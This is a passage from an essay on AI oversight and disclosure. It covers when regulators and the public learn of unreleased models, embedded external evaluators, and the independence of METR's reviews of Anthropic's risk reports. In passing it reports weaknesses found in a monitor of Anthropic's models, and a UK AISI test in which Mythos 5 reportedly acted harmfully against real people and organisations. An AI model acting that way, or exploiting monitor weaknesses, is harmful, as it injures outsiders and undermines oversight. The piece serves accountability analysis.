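| EU AI Act | Commission probably hears during training, if the developer plans to sell in the EU | Probably no notice |
| US order of 2023, now revoked | Federal government hears before or during training | The same |
| Anthropic's voluntary policy | Public hears within about seven months of first internal use | The same |

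The public would learn about the second model only under the voluntary policy. The revoked American order was the only measure that clearly required a company to tell a government it was training the model.

### What outside testers may publish

Outside testers could fill some of this gap, because they can see a model before the public does. In the autumn of 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's, and they had begun work by November. He writes that the 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence "advocated similar steps across the industry", and he wants embedded evaluators to be one of five elements of a future law.

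An evaluator with that much access would probably have known about Model 2 as soon as staff started using it widely, but could have told others only if the evaluator's agreement allowed it. Evaluators who get the same access as employees can easily be held to the same secrecy, through a non-disclosure agreement like the one Toby Manning signed before AlphaGo's match.

Testers sometimes publish criticism in their own words. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* and concludes, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey as evidence, citing the small sample, the wording and earlier research on how badly people answer such questions. The published criticism suggests that Anthropic did not have full control over the text.

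The review also shows how scope can limit an independent tester. METR notes that its conclusions apply to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so they don't cover Claude Mythos Preview. A reader could use the review to judge the February report soundly and still know nothing about the strongest model Anthropic had by then.

In other cases the company summarizes the tester's findings. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic assesses the model's risk in automated AI research as low and writes that external testing by METR "produced findings consistent with this assessment". That may be accurate, but that wording can describe either strong support or a test too weak to contradict the company, and a reader needs METR's own account to tell which.

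The August risk report contains a similar summary. A METR staff member looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors Anthropic's models and found several new ones. Anthropic added that none was "as severe as the ones we were already aware of". Thezvi first found this reassuring, then realized Anthropic was also admitting that it already knew of worse weaknesses.

Summaries can also be wrong by accident. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic openly corrected its summary of findings by Eleos AI Research, an organization that studies the welfare of AI systems, to match the latest version of Eleos's report. Anthropic could do this because Eleos had its own report to check the summary against.

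Government testers are more independent, at least in principle. In early August 2026, according to 吕, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that Mythos 5 had carried out sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organizations during a test. The institute had removed the model's safeguards and given it internet access. Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts when it published its risk report that month, so outsiders heard about the model's behaviour before its developer had finished investigating it. But Anthropic had already described Mythos 5. Revealing a secret model would be a bigger step, and a company might stop sharing its unreleased models with a tester that did so.

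Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets fairly detailed rules for outside reviewers, with separate sections on how to choose them, what access they get and when, and what their reviews contain. Since April 2026 the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewers, which makes it harder for managers to pick a friendly one. But Thezvi points out that the trust did not request a review of the August report, the first to disclose Model 2.

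METR's October assessment of Anthropic includes scores for Model 3 Early and Model 4. It shows that outsiders can learn from even a short entry on a graph that an undescribed model exists and roughly how it compares with the public ones.

Embedded evaluators could state regularly, perhaps every three months, whether the company was using a model clearly better than its best public one and, if so, how much better it was and when its main training run had ended. This would not give away a training method, but developers would rightly object that it tells rivals where they stand. Delaying the statement by a month or two would partly address that objection and still provide the information sooner than half-yearly risk reports do. The statement would be most useful if the company could request security-related redactions but not edit the conclusion, and if the evaluators could say when they disagreed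 with a redaction.
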